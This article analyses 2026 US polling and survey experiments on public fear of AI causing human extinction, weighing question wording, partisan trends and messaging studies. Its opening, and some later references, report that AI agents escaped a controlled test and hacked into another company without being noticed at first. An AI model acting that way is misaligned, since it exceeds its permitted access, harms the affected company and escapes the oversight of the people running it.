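After Jain's voters answered in May and June, the idea that AI could wipe out humanity became ordinary political news. OpenAI revealed that some of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company, and that neither company had noticed at first. In September a researcher at Anthropic publicly quit because he feared AI might be on a path to wiping out humanity. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic scientist, put the chance of that happening within a decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

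Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote a blog post in favour of a slowdown, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed, according to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026). Sanders proposed a bill to ban superintelligence. Trump rejected the idea because he wanted America to lead the race.

Four large polls followed within two weeks:

| Poll | Dates | Adults | Stated margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
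| Politico and Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 | 2.2 points |
| CBS News and YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 | not given here |
| Reuters and Ipsos | 17–20 September | 1,277 | 3 points |
| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 September | 1,202 | 3.5 points |

The polls' margins of error aren't quite comparable. Politico's 2.2 points matches the formula for a simple random sample of 2,064 people, so it doesn't account for weighting. Quinnipiac's 3.5 points is well above the 2.8 that the formula gives for its sample.

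Many respondents had recently heard the warnings. Ipsos found that 69% had followed the news that big AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and the Pro-Human Assembly met on the last day of Politico's fieldwork.

### How Politico got 63% and Quinnipiac got 73%

Politico reported that "63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Public First had asked how great the risk was. The 63% combines the 17% who thought it almost certain that AI would eventually destroy humanity, the 20% who saw a significant risk and the 26% who saw a moderate one, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

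The two stronger answers add up to 37%, and another 37% saw a smaller risk, saw none or didn't know. The headline therefore depends on how the 26% in the middle are counted. Including them among the worried means 63% of Americans see a real risk, but the headline could instead have been that 63% didn't call the risk significant.

"Moderate" is also vague. One person might use it for a 5% chance and another for a 40% chance. It isn't obvious which answer Hubinger would have picked for his 10%.

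Some outlets went further than Politico. Common Dreams changed "say" to "fear" in its headline, and Landymore (2026) chose the title *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. But Public First had asked how big the risk was, and people can think a risk is moderate without being afraid of it. CBS gave its own poll two headlines. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) stresses that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it. The title of Salvanto's video report, *Most Americans think AI will harm humans, CBS News polling shows*, presents harm as something most people expect, but the article reports only that most people worry about it.

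The 73% in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) combines the 38% who were very concerned and the 35% who were somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". This is easy to agree with because it is such a weak claim.

The figure isn't new. In July 2023 YouGov polled 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution. Three in four Democrats and Republicans alike believed that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports. In Quinnipiac's poll that year, 54% said AI *will* threaten humanity rather than help it, according to The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity*. Quinnipiac worded its later question differently, so the rise from 54% to 73% is very weak evidence that concern has grown.

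The polls agree much better on the strongest answers. A poll of 2,545 adults from a probability panel on 9–13 October, reported in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), makes a third comparison possible:

| Poll | Strongest answers | Share | Share with milder answers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Very concerned about human survival | 38% | 73% |
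| Politico | Destruction almost certain, or a significant risk | 37% | 63% |
| ABC, Washington Post and Ipsos | High risk of human extinction | 33% | not reported |

Some of this agreement must be coincidence, since the questions differ. Still, a third of adults or slightly more seem willing to describe the danger in strong terms when a pollster mentions it.

The 17% who told Public First that destruction was almost certain are harder to explain. Bogus answers, which Pew put at 4–7% in opt-in samples, are too few to account for them. Yet in Jain's poll only about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and ranked AI among their top two issues. If many voters expected extinction soon, more would have ranked AI that high. Because Public First's question used the word "eventually", some of the 17% may have been thinking of the distant future. Others may have picked the strongest answer to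 show how much they dislike AI.

(The number 73 is a trap for anyone trying to remember these polls. In the Reuters poll, 73% worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 73% also put safety ahead of staying in the lead. In October, 73% told ABC's pollsters that there was a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems.)

### AI acting alone or in the wrong hands

Some of the people who told Quinnipiac that they were very concerned about human survival may have been thinking of terrorists using AI to design a virus, rather than of rogue AI. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm, and 12% gave no opinion.

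CBS found the same order without making people choose between the two fears. Most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and even more worried that people would misuse it. The two results are compatible because someone who fears misuse more may still fear both. In Quinnipiac's poll, at least 25% of adults (73 plus 52, minus 100) must have been both concerned about human survival and more concerned about misuse than about autonomous agents.

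Recent events could have made people worry more about AI acting alone or about people misusing it. The agents that broke into another company were a vivid example of the first, but most people have far more experience of fraud, fake videos and other harm that people do on purpose. ABC's question about hacking doesn't separate the two worries, since it could bring to mind an escaped agent or a criminal using a chatbot.

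Before any of this happened, Fox News polled 1,004 registered voters between 28 February and 2 March about whether AI would eventually take control of humans. *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports that 52% were extremely or very concerned about this, and 47% were not very or not at all concerned. Fox didn't offer "somewhat concerned", which was Quinnipiac's second answer, so mildly worried voters had to choose between "very" and "not very" concerned. If Fox had used Quinnipiac's scale, the 52% might have been lower and the share with some concern higher.

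### Slowing down, pausing and stopping

Americans clearly want more caution, but the size of the majority varies from poll to poll. An Associated Press-NORC poll published in October, reported in Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), asked only about speed, while the September polls asked what should be done:

| Poll | Answers | Shares |
|---|---|---|
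| Politico | AI is "good enough", so pause development to reduce risks; or continue because of the benefits | 48% and 31% |
| Reuters | Slowing development would be good; or bad | 55% and 13% |
| Quinnipiac | Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated; or slow down | 30% and 47% |
| Quinnipiac | Support independent safety standards even if they slow development; or oppose them | 86% and 9% |
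| AP-NORC | Development is too fast; about right; or too slow | 64%, 27% and 8% |

Support for halting AI was 48% in Politico's poll and 30% in Quinnipiac's. The different answer choices explain this gap more simply than a drop in support would. Quinnipiac offered four answers, including slowing down, while Politico's respondents had to choose between pausing and carrying on. If opinion was the same in both polls and everyone who told Quinnipiac "stop" would have told Politico "pause", the other 18 points of Politico's 48% would have come mainly from the 47% who preferred to slow down. The rest of that group would have chosen to continue or said they didn't know.

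Both of Politico's answers also included a reason. People who don't want another version of ChatGPT can easily agree with "good enough" without ever having considered the risks. Mentioning the benefits might likewise have attracted people who would otherwise have had no opinion. Even so, 22% said they didn't know.

"Stop" can also mean different things. Quinnipiac's version is a pause until somebody can evaluate safety. CBS concluded that people didn't want to stop development, but a respondent who would reject a permanent halt might well accept a temporary one.

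Many people support more than one policy when they can judge each separately. Future of Life Institute's *FLI Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) reports an October 2025 survey in which nearly three-quarters of Americans supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until it was proven safe, so at least a third must have supported both. These answers can be consistent, because a person can prefer a pause and accept heavy regulation as second best. Still, the institute campaigns for limits on AI, which is a reason to look closely at the survey's wording.

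Polls from 2023 already showed that the choices offered affect the results. AI Impacts' review of that year's polls cites one by Public First in which only 33% wanted to slow AI development, while 39% wanted it to continue at about the same pace and 11% wanted it to accelerate. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 72% preferred slowing down and 8% speeding up. Public First had given people a comfortable middle answer, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

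Most Americans also thought AI was moving too fast before the summer's incidents. In May, 71% said so in an Economist/YouGov poll, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). AP-NORC found a lower share in October, 64%, though the different pollster and sample could explain the gap.

### Safety and the race with China

When pollsters make them choose, most Americans seem unmoved by Trump's argument that a slowdown would give China an advantage. In the Reuters poll, 73% thought it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% to stay ahead of the rest of the world. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose between safety and staying at the forefront of innovation, 81% chose safety and 14% innovation, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026).

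Neither of these choices mentioned China. A Fox poll in December 2025 did, and *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten voters wanted a careful approach, while two in ten preferred to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Mentioning China doesn't seem to have made much difference. The word "safely" may have made more, because few people will say they would rather do something unsafely.

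CBS, however, found that people wanted to slow AI development and also thought the country must outpace China. AP-NORC's results help to explain this. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half thought the same about competing with China. These were separate questions, so people could rate both as highly important, and at least roughly a quarter of adults must have done so. If asked to choose, most of them would presumably pick control, and the result would not show their interest in competing with China.

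Whether the two aims conflict depends on what China does. People may think a careful America would still be ahead, or that China would agree to slow down too, as Sanders hopes. They might answer very differently if told that China would carry on regardless than if told that there would be a treaty.

Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, gave a similar account of its 2024 polling in TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*. He said people don't see stopping AI as an option but think it seems risky to give the industry free rein, so they want "some third way". In that poll, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach over being the first country with extremely powerful AI. Colson's institute favours this middle course, and its question used the word "careful", but polls by news organisations with no such aim have also found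 this preference.

In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in early 2026, only 5% of Americans said AI would have a positive effect on competition with China over the next ten years, while 43% expected a negative effect and 30% weren't sure.

### What changed when pollsters repeated a question

Most of the September questions were new, so they can't show whether Americans had become more worried. Answers to the few that pollsters had asked before had changed surprisingly little. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In March, before the agents escaped, the figure had been 55%, up 11 points from a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

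Reuters reported that 39% of respondents thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August and the highest since it began asking in March. If both polls had a margin of error of 3 points, the margin on the change is about 4.2 points, so the new high could be due to chance.

The Annenberg surveys of early and mid 2026 have an advantage over all of these, because 1,241 people took part in both. Expectations about AI's effect on the country hardly changed, which is consistent with the national figures. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose by 12.5 points (interval 9 to 16) among those who answered twice. It rose among both Republicans (39% to 54%) and Democrats (57% to 69%).

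Asking people twice also makes it possible to check for non-attitudes. The correlation between people's two answers about AI's effect on the country was 0.64. This is higher than Converse's correlations of 0.3 to 0.5, but his interviews were two years apart and Annenberg's were only about four months apart, which favors Annenberg. Still, 0.64 is almost as high as the correlation for how often people used AI (0.66), which they could report from memory. Many Americans seem to have a real opinion about whether AI will be good or bad for the country. Their opinions about extinction, which Annenberg didn't ask about, may be less settled.

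Over a longer period, attitudes towards AI have worsened, though not steadily. Gallup (2026) found that Americans, especially young adults, had become less positive about AI after two years of improving attitudes. The share who were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026).

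Young people's views may have changed the most. In Pew's 2021 survey, adults under 30 were less likely than those over 65 to be more concerned than excited about AI. In Annenberg's survey from early 2026, 53% of people under 30 expected AI to harm the country, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over. Pew and Annenberg asked different questions, but ABC and AP-NORC also found young adults gloomier than older ones, so the age pattern Annenberg found is probably real.

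### Liberals and conservatives drift apart

Concern about AI used to be slightly more common on the right. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026) gives the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, counting people who lean towards a party as members of it:

| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
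|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| 2022 | 38% | 45% | 31% |
| 2023 | 52% | 59% | 46% |
| 2024 | 51% | 55% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 | 52% | 49% | 56% |

The national figure for concern was 52% in both 2023 and 2026, because a 10-point rise among Democrats offset a 10-point fall among Republicans. Most of the change came from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Moderates in both parties hardly changed. Pew did the 2026 survey in June, so the events of late summer can't have caused the shift.

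YouGov asked a narrower question, about AI ending humanity, and found a similar rise in concern among liberals, of 19 points since 2023. It found almost no change among conservatives, even though they had become more relaxed about AI in daily life. If party loyalty alone drove the answers, one would expect both concerns to have fallen among conservatives.

The size of the partisan gap depends on the question. The table compares Harris and Trump voters for Politico, and liberals and conservatives for YouGov's trend. The last row comes from an Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September, reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

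| What people said | Left | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity (Politico) | 17% | 17% | 0 |
| Almost certain, or a significant risk (Politico) | 43% | 34% | 9 |
| High risk of human extinction (ABC) | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity (YouGov) | 61% | 44% | 17 |
| The risks of AI are very serious (Economist/YouGov) | 53% | 29% | 24 |

The gap is widest for the question about risks in general. Those could include job losses, environmental damage and inequality, on which the parties have long disagreed. Similarly, ABC found that 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would increase economic inequality.

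Fox's March poll is an exception. Its most worried groups included very conservative voters (63%) and Republicans (58%), compared with 52% of all voters. This is possibly because Fox asked about AI taking *control*, a word that may trouble people who distrust powerful institutions, including the followers of Bannon and Allen. But Fox also conducted its poll months before the other four in the table, and only among registered voters.

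Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and Republicans may be following him while Democrats react against him. Consistent with this, the largest rise in concern among Democrats since 2023 came in the last two years, after he returned to office. But Republican concern had already begun to fall by 2024. Liberals may also have come to associate AI with the billionaires who own it and the administration that backs them. Nobody seems to have tested these explanations against each other.

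AI was still less divisive than most issues in American politics. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports that in early 2026, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. That 65-point gap was the smallest among the issues tested, compared with 75 or 76 points for immigration, inflation and the economy. The gap was still large, but the question was mostly about Harris and Trump.

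Annenberg's later tables sort people into parties slightly differently from its earlier ones. In the later tables, 45% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans in early 2026 expected AI to harm the country, compared with 47% and 35% in the earlier tables. The 7-point gap in the later tables could just about be chance once the margin of error allows for weighting, and by the summer the gap was 5 points. The parties differed much more clearly on regulation, though majorities of both thought in the summer that the government had done too little (80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans).

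### October, and the midterm elections

Concern about AI showed no sign of falling in the October polls. In ABC's poll, 33% saw a high risk of extinction, 57% thought AI was bad for society and 42% thought it was good. Two-thirds thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, and two-thirds disapproved of how Trump was handling it. But ABC's respondents answered two to four weeks after Quinnipiac's and Politico's, so the results show only that concern lasted a month.

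ABC also asked about several risks at once, and extinction came last:

- hacking of secure computer systems (73%)
- the loss of many jobs (65%)
- people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI (62%)
- greater economic inequality (54%)
- human extinction (33%)

These are the shares who saw a high risk of each, so a low ranking for extinction doesn't mean that people cared less about it. A careful respondent who saw a 90% chance of some hacking and a 10% chance of extinction might call only the hacking a high risk, even though that chance of extinction would be far more serious.

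Less than two weeks before the vote on 3 November, AI was a prominent issue in close races for governor in Ohio and for the Senate in Ohio and Michigan, according to iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, a Czech article based on the Washington Post's reporting. Some Republican candidates were distancing themselves from Trump's approach. The dispute was mainly about data centres. In ABC's poll, 72% of respondents and 58% of Republicans opposed having one in their own community.

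Opposition to data centres is probably a poor measure of fear of extinction, since people can object to the noise, water use or electricity bills without having an opinion about superintelligence. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* describes the two as separate forms of hostility to AI. Annenberg's surveys support this distinction, since opposition to data centres jumped while expectations of harm to the country stayed level.

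A voter can also have several worries and rank them. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was jobs, including his own, and imagined self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. He then brought up *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody". A pollster could have counted him among those concerned about human survival, even though that was not his main worry.

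Neither party had much to gain from the issue in October. In ABC's poll, 26% trusted Democrats more to handle AI, 19% trusted Republicans more and 49% trusted neither. The two parties were about level in April. These figures don't show how many people voted with AI in mind, and candidates may talk about AI because it is in the news or because their opponent is vulnerable on it. Jain's finding that only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues is a better guide to how much it mattered to them, but it predates the summer's incidents, and the share could have risen since.

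## Experiments that changed how AI risk was described

While most voters were ranking AI below other issues, critics and campaigners were arguing about whether to talk to them about extinction. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*. Critics argue that talk of a speculative catastrophe draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake videos. Some add that this suits the technology companies. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports a House of Lords warning that extinction fears must not distract policymakers, and adds that rich countries' fear of extinction can hide the harm AI does in poorer ones.

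Others think worries about AI reinforce one another, as *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues. On this view, someone who learns that companies can't fully control their systems may also trust those companies less with jobs and privacy.

### Headlines about extinction and concern about present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction argument on 10,800 people in three survey experiments. They preregistered the experiments, which means they wrote down their predictions before collecting any data. All the participants came from Prolific, in samples balanced for gender and ideology:

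- **Study 1** (February 2024): 3,000 Americans
- **Study 2** (May 2024): 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons
- **Study 3** (June 2024): 4,800 Americans

Each study randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines: one group read about AI as a threat to humanity, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. The fourth, a control group, read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that what the groups read would differ in topic but not style.

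People then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The table gives the average change in these ratings among people who read the extinction headlines. An asterisk marks a change that looked statistically significant only before Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They had preregistered 69 hypotheses, so at the usual threshold three or four would look significant by chance even if every true effect were zero.

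| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36* | +0.07 |
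| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42* | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point out of five. Six of the seven changes for immediate harms were also increases, but only one remained statistically significant after the correction.

The only result that looks like distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which just missed significance after the correction (adjusted p = 0.051). Study 3, which had more participants, found a small rise. The average of the two is a fall of about 0.15 points, which could easily be chance, but the gap between them is larger than chance would normally produce. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British, and participants in that study rated one statement of each kind instead of all of them. Either difference might explain the gap.

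The published p-values can also be used to estimate how large a distraction effect Study 3 could have missed. The impact rating rose by 0.11 with a p-value of 0.45, which implies a standard error of about 0.15, so the true effect was probably between −0.18 and +0.40. The interval for the likelihood rating is nearly the same. Study 3 rules out a fall of more than about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale in either rating, at least straight after reading and among people like its participants.

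People thought existential harm was less likely than immediate harm, whatever they had read. They rated the impact of both about the same, which is strange because the immediate harms were things like bias and misinformation. Perhaps many people gave everything a high score, or had trouble imagining the catastrophe they were rating.

### Attention in politics

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes the experiments to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far. A survey respondent can rate every danger 9 out of 10, but a parliament has limited time for debate and a research funder has limited money. Hoes and Gilardi also studied members of the public, whereas the House of Lords was worried about policymakers. Hoes herself was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks doesn't *automatically* reduce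 alertness to present ones.

The control group also makes the test easier to pass, because the article seems to measure effects against people who read nothing. If a newspaper has room for only one story about AI, a story about extinction replaces one about, say, biased hiring software. The relevant comparison would then be with people who read about immediate harms.

Hoes and Gilardi also collected some measures that force a choice, such as a ranking of risks, and asked about signing a petition. The article omits these results and focuses on the three ratings. A ranking would test distraction better, because one danger can move up only if another moves down.

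### The proposal to campaign on concrete harms

Some people who fear extinction from AI also want campaigners to talk about it less, but for a different reason. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warning about extinction is a poor way to get the public to demand regulation. Two of them work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion on AI. They want campaigns to start with AI's effects on jobs, children and relationships, then use the resulting public pressure to win rules that also reduce catastrophic risks.

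Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage more with things they can relate to their own lives. They admit that they borrowed these ideas from other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that the ideas apply to AI. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, is an obvious counterexample, since they credit it with influencing opinion and policy. They answer that viewers knew about Hiroshima, and many had lived through the bombing of cities, whereas nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

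A June 2025 survey polled about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). People ranked AI below war, climate change, unemployment and several other problems. But 60% were concerned about its effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 69% worried that their child might start a romantic relationship with an AI.

The survey also asked people to place themselves between fifteen pairs of opposing statements. A clustering algorithm sorted them into twenty groups by their answers, and Trippenbach and colleagues recommend two of these groups as the easiest to mobilise:

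- **Tech-Positive Urbanites**, about 20 million people across the five countries. They are well educated, use AI a lot and often join protests. They are twice as likely as average to say that AI could soon do almost everything in their job.
- **World Guardians**, about 31 million people. They are fairly affluent, somewhat older and socially progressive, and they vote and sign petitions. They worry less about their own jobs than about society, and 60% think there is too little regulation of AI.

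The researchers chose these groups partly because their members were already politically active and worried about AI, so the survey can't show that a message about jobs would make them more active.

The second source of data is closer to an experiment. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Jobs scored highest, followed by children. Existential risk came last, behind weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health.

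This is decent evidence about which messages people prefer, but much weaker evidence about what would persuade them, because there was no control group and participants didn't have to act on anything they read. The scores only compare the messages with each other, so they don't show how persuasive any message is or whether it works better than saying nothing.

Each theme also had only three messages. A single line about an AI therapist that "made me doubt what's even real" lowered the whole mental health theme's result, and a badly written line about extinction could have done the same to existential risk. According to the abstract, existential risk did worst "across all demographics", but in the results it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. In focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely saw them as a reason for political action, and many thought it was up to them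 to retrain.

Part of the argument is also out of date. The paper, published in November 2025, found no strong evidence of growing public concern about extinction. By August 2026, the share of Americans naming AI in answer to the Existential Risk Observatory's open question had more than doubled since 2024. In September, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that people outside the AI companies increasingly heard the warnings as a safety alarm, and compared the warnings to a Boeing safety chief announcing a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe before take-off. The October 2025 ranking might well come out differently today, though this doesn't prove that extinction is now the better message.

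### Winning support for the wrong measures

Concrete messages could also succeed without reducing the larger danger, as Trippenbach and colleagues themselves point out. They hope that anger about chatbots and teenage suicide will lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, all of which could later apply to more dangerous systems. But they warn that governments might stop at parental controls or content warnings, which would calm the public without giving regulators any new capacity.

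Research for American political campaigns gives some reason to take this seriously. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) combines survey experiments on more than a thousand videos and finds that populist videos about AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. The sample script promises anyone who loses their job to AI a new one, with income protected up to $250,000, and makes corporations and billionaires pay. It may be good policy, but it wouldn't make anyone test an AI system for anything. (It also opens by saying that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, so a message about jobs can be as apocalyptic as one about extinction.)

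Two randomised experiments suggest that even warnings about jobs have limited effect. In a March 2024 study of 2,440 Americans, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some participants that experts expected AI to threaten jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no date. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the warnings taken together raised concern about technological unemployment but didn't change support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation.

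According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 date significantly raised people's worry about losing a job, perhaps because they found it more believable than the nearer dates. This suggests that short AI timelines may not create urgency, though people might find them more believable now than they did in early 2024.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, run in late 2024 with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read an invented politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about what automation and AI would mean for jobs and the economy. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 points and the balanced one by 4, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

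But wanting intervention didn't make people more willing to act. About 45% of the control group said they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org. The pessimistic statement didn't significantly change that share, and the other two statements lowered it by 3 to 3.5 percentage points. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation. This overstates their result, because the pessimistic statement had no significant effect. Only about 3% of people actually signed a petition, so stated willingness is a poor guide to action. Trippenbach and colleagues measured stated willingness but not action.

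### Articles and videos, tested before and after

The earliest tests of extinction warnings, in the Existential Risk Observatory's first two surveys, had no control group. The articles and videos used in December 2022 included a CNN piece on Stephen Hawking and a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie. In April 2023, each of seven groups of 50 Americans got a different article or video. Participants answered an open question about causes of extinction before and after seeing the material. The Observatory counted a person as more aware if AI appeared in their answer for the first time or moved up their list.

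An item from *The Economist* made the largest share of people more aware of AI risk, 52%, and two from Fox News made the smallest share more aware, around 30%. A *Time* article by Yudkowsky raised people's average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 11 percentage points, the largest increase. Another *Time* article raised it by only about 4 points.

The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets persuade better, since more than 80% of people had some trust in the more effective ones and under 60%, on average, trusted Fox. With 50 people per item, though, each share has a margin of error of about 13 or 14 points. The items also differed in content. One of the Fox items was about the White House's response to concerns about AI, which isn't really a warning. To test the effect of trust, the Observatory would have had to show the same text under different logos.

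The second answer also no longer measures unprompted awareness. Anyone who has just read that AI could wipe out humanity, and is then asked what could do so, can work out what the researcher has in mind. It's more surprising that about half of people didn't move AI up their list.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* shows how unreliable such changes can be. People estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered, read one of eleven short arguments, and estimated it again. In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The real arguments raised the average estimate by about 1.3 points.

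One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, consisting only of the claim that AI might contribute a lot to making music. People rated it the third most compelling. In an early round of 40 people, each argument had counterarguments printed below it, and three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them. People who answered with a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because it's hard to hit the same number twice.

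### The Harvard book talk

In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience also asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the audience's views before and after the event.

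About 180 people attended, and 89 answered an anonymous survey both before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies could proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%.

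The change in the median makes the talk look more persuasive than it was. A median can only jump from one range to the next, here by 20 points, while the mean rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it. Newcomers moved most:

| Had read or heard about the topic | People | Went up | Went down | Average change (points) |
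|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| At expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Kestin and Soares tentatively suggest that the experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments. The evidence for this is very weak, because the −4 comes from two people who each moved down by about one range. The survey also asked about familiarity only after the event, so someone whose mind the talk had just changed might have reported knowing little about the subject beforehand.

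The audience had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with that title, and their average estimate was already 50.5% beforehand, compared with 16% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Another 40 people took the first survey but not the second, and if unconvinced people were more likely to leave early, the reported rise is too large. Those who stayed may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous survey. The speaker was also one of the two people who reported the results.

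A control group would deal with several of these problems. Suppose half of the people who wanted tickets had gone to a talk on black holes instead, and had answered the same two surveys. The effect of Soares's talk would then be

(after − before, AI talk) − (after − before, black holes)

Comparing the two audiences cancels out anything that affects both equally, such as answering the same question twice, but not the pressure to agree with a speaker on AI, which only one audience would feel.

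In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 718 Americans articles that described AI either in human terms (such as "how they think") or in neutral ones. The choice of words made little or no difference to readers' perceptions of AI. Another 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet about catastrophic risks, but the study only compared their answers before and after reading it.

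The Doomsday readers took a clearly more negative view of AI's effect on society. They also seemed to lose confidence in safety testing, which would matter to campaigners who want more of it. But the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, so the second set may simply have drawn more sceptical answers. Comparing the Doomsday readers' change with that of the other groups, who answered the same two sets, would have settled this. The result was inconclusive for views on whether humans might lose control of AI, the packet's main subject.

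### Fear, hope and a real incident

In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna, then a master's student at Oxford, describes an experiment in which she randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. One read a frightening article about catastrophic AI risk, one read a hopeful article about promising efforts to reduce that risk, and one read an article that mixed the two. The fourth was the control group.

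The frightening article raised people's sense of the risk most. Among its readers, 9% called existential risk from AI "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. It also raised support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. All three articles raised support for regulation, and the differences between them weren't significant, so campaigners who want regulation may not need to frighten people. People also found the frightening article less credible. However, she tested only one article of each kind and warns that she ran too many statistical tests without firm predictions.

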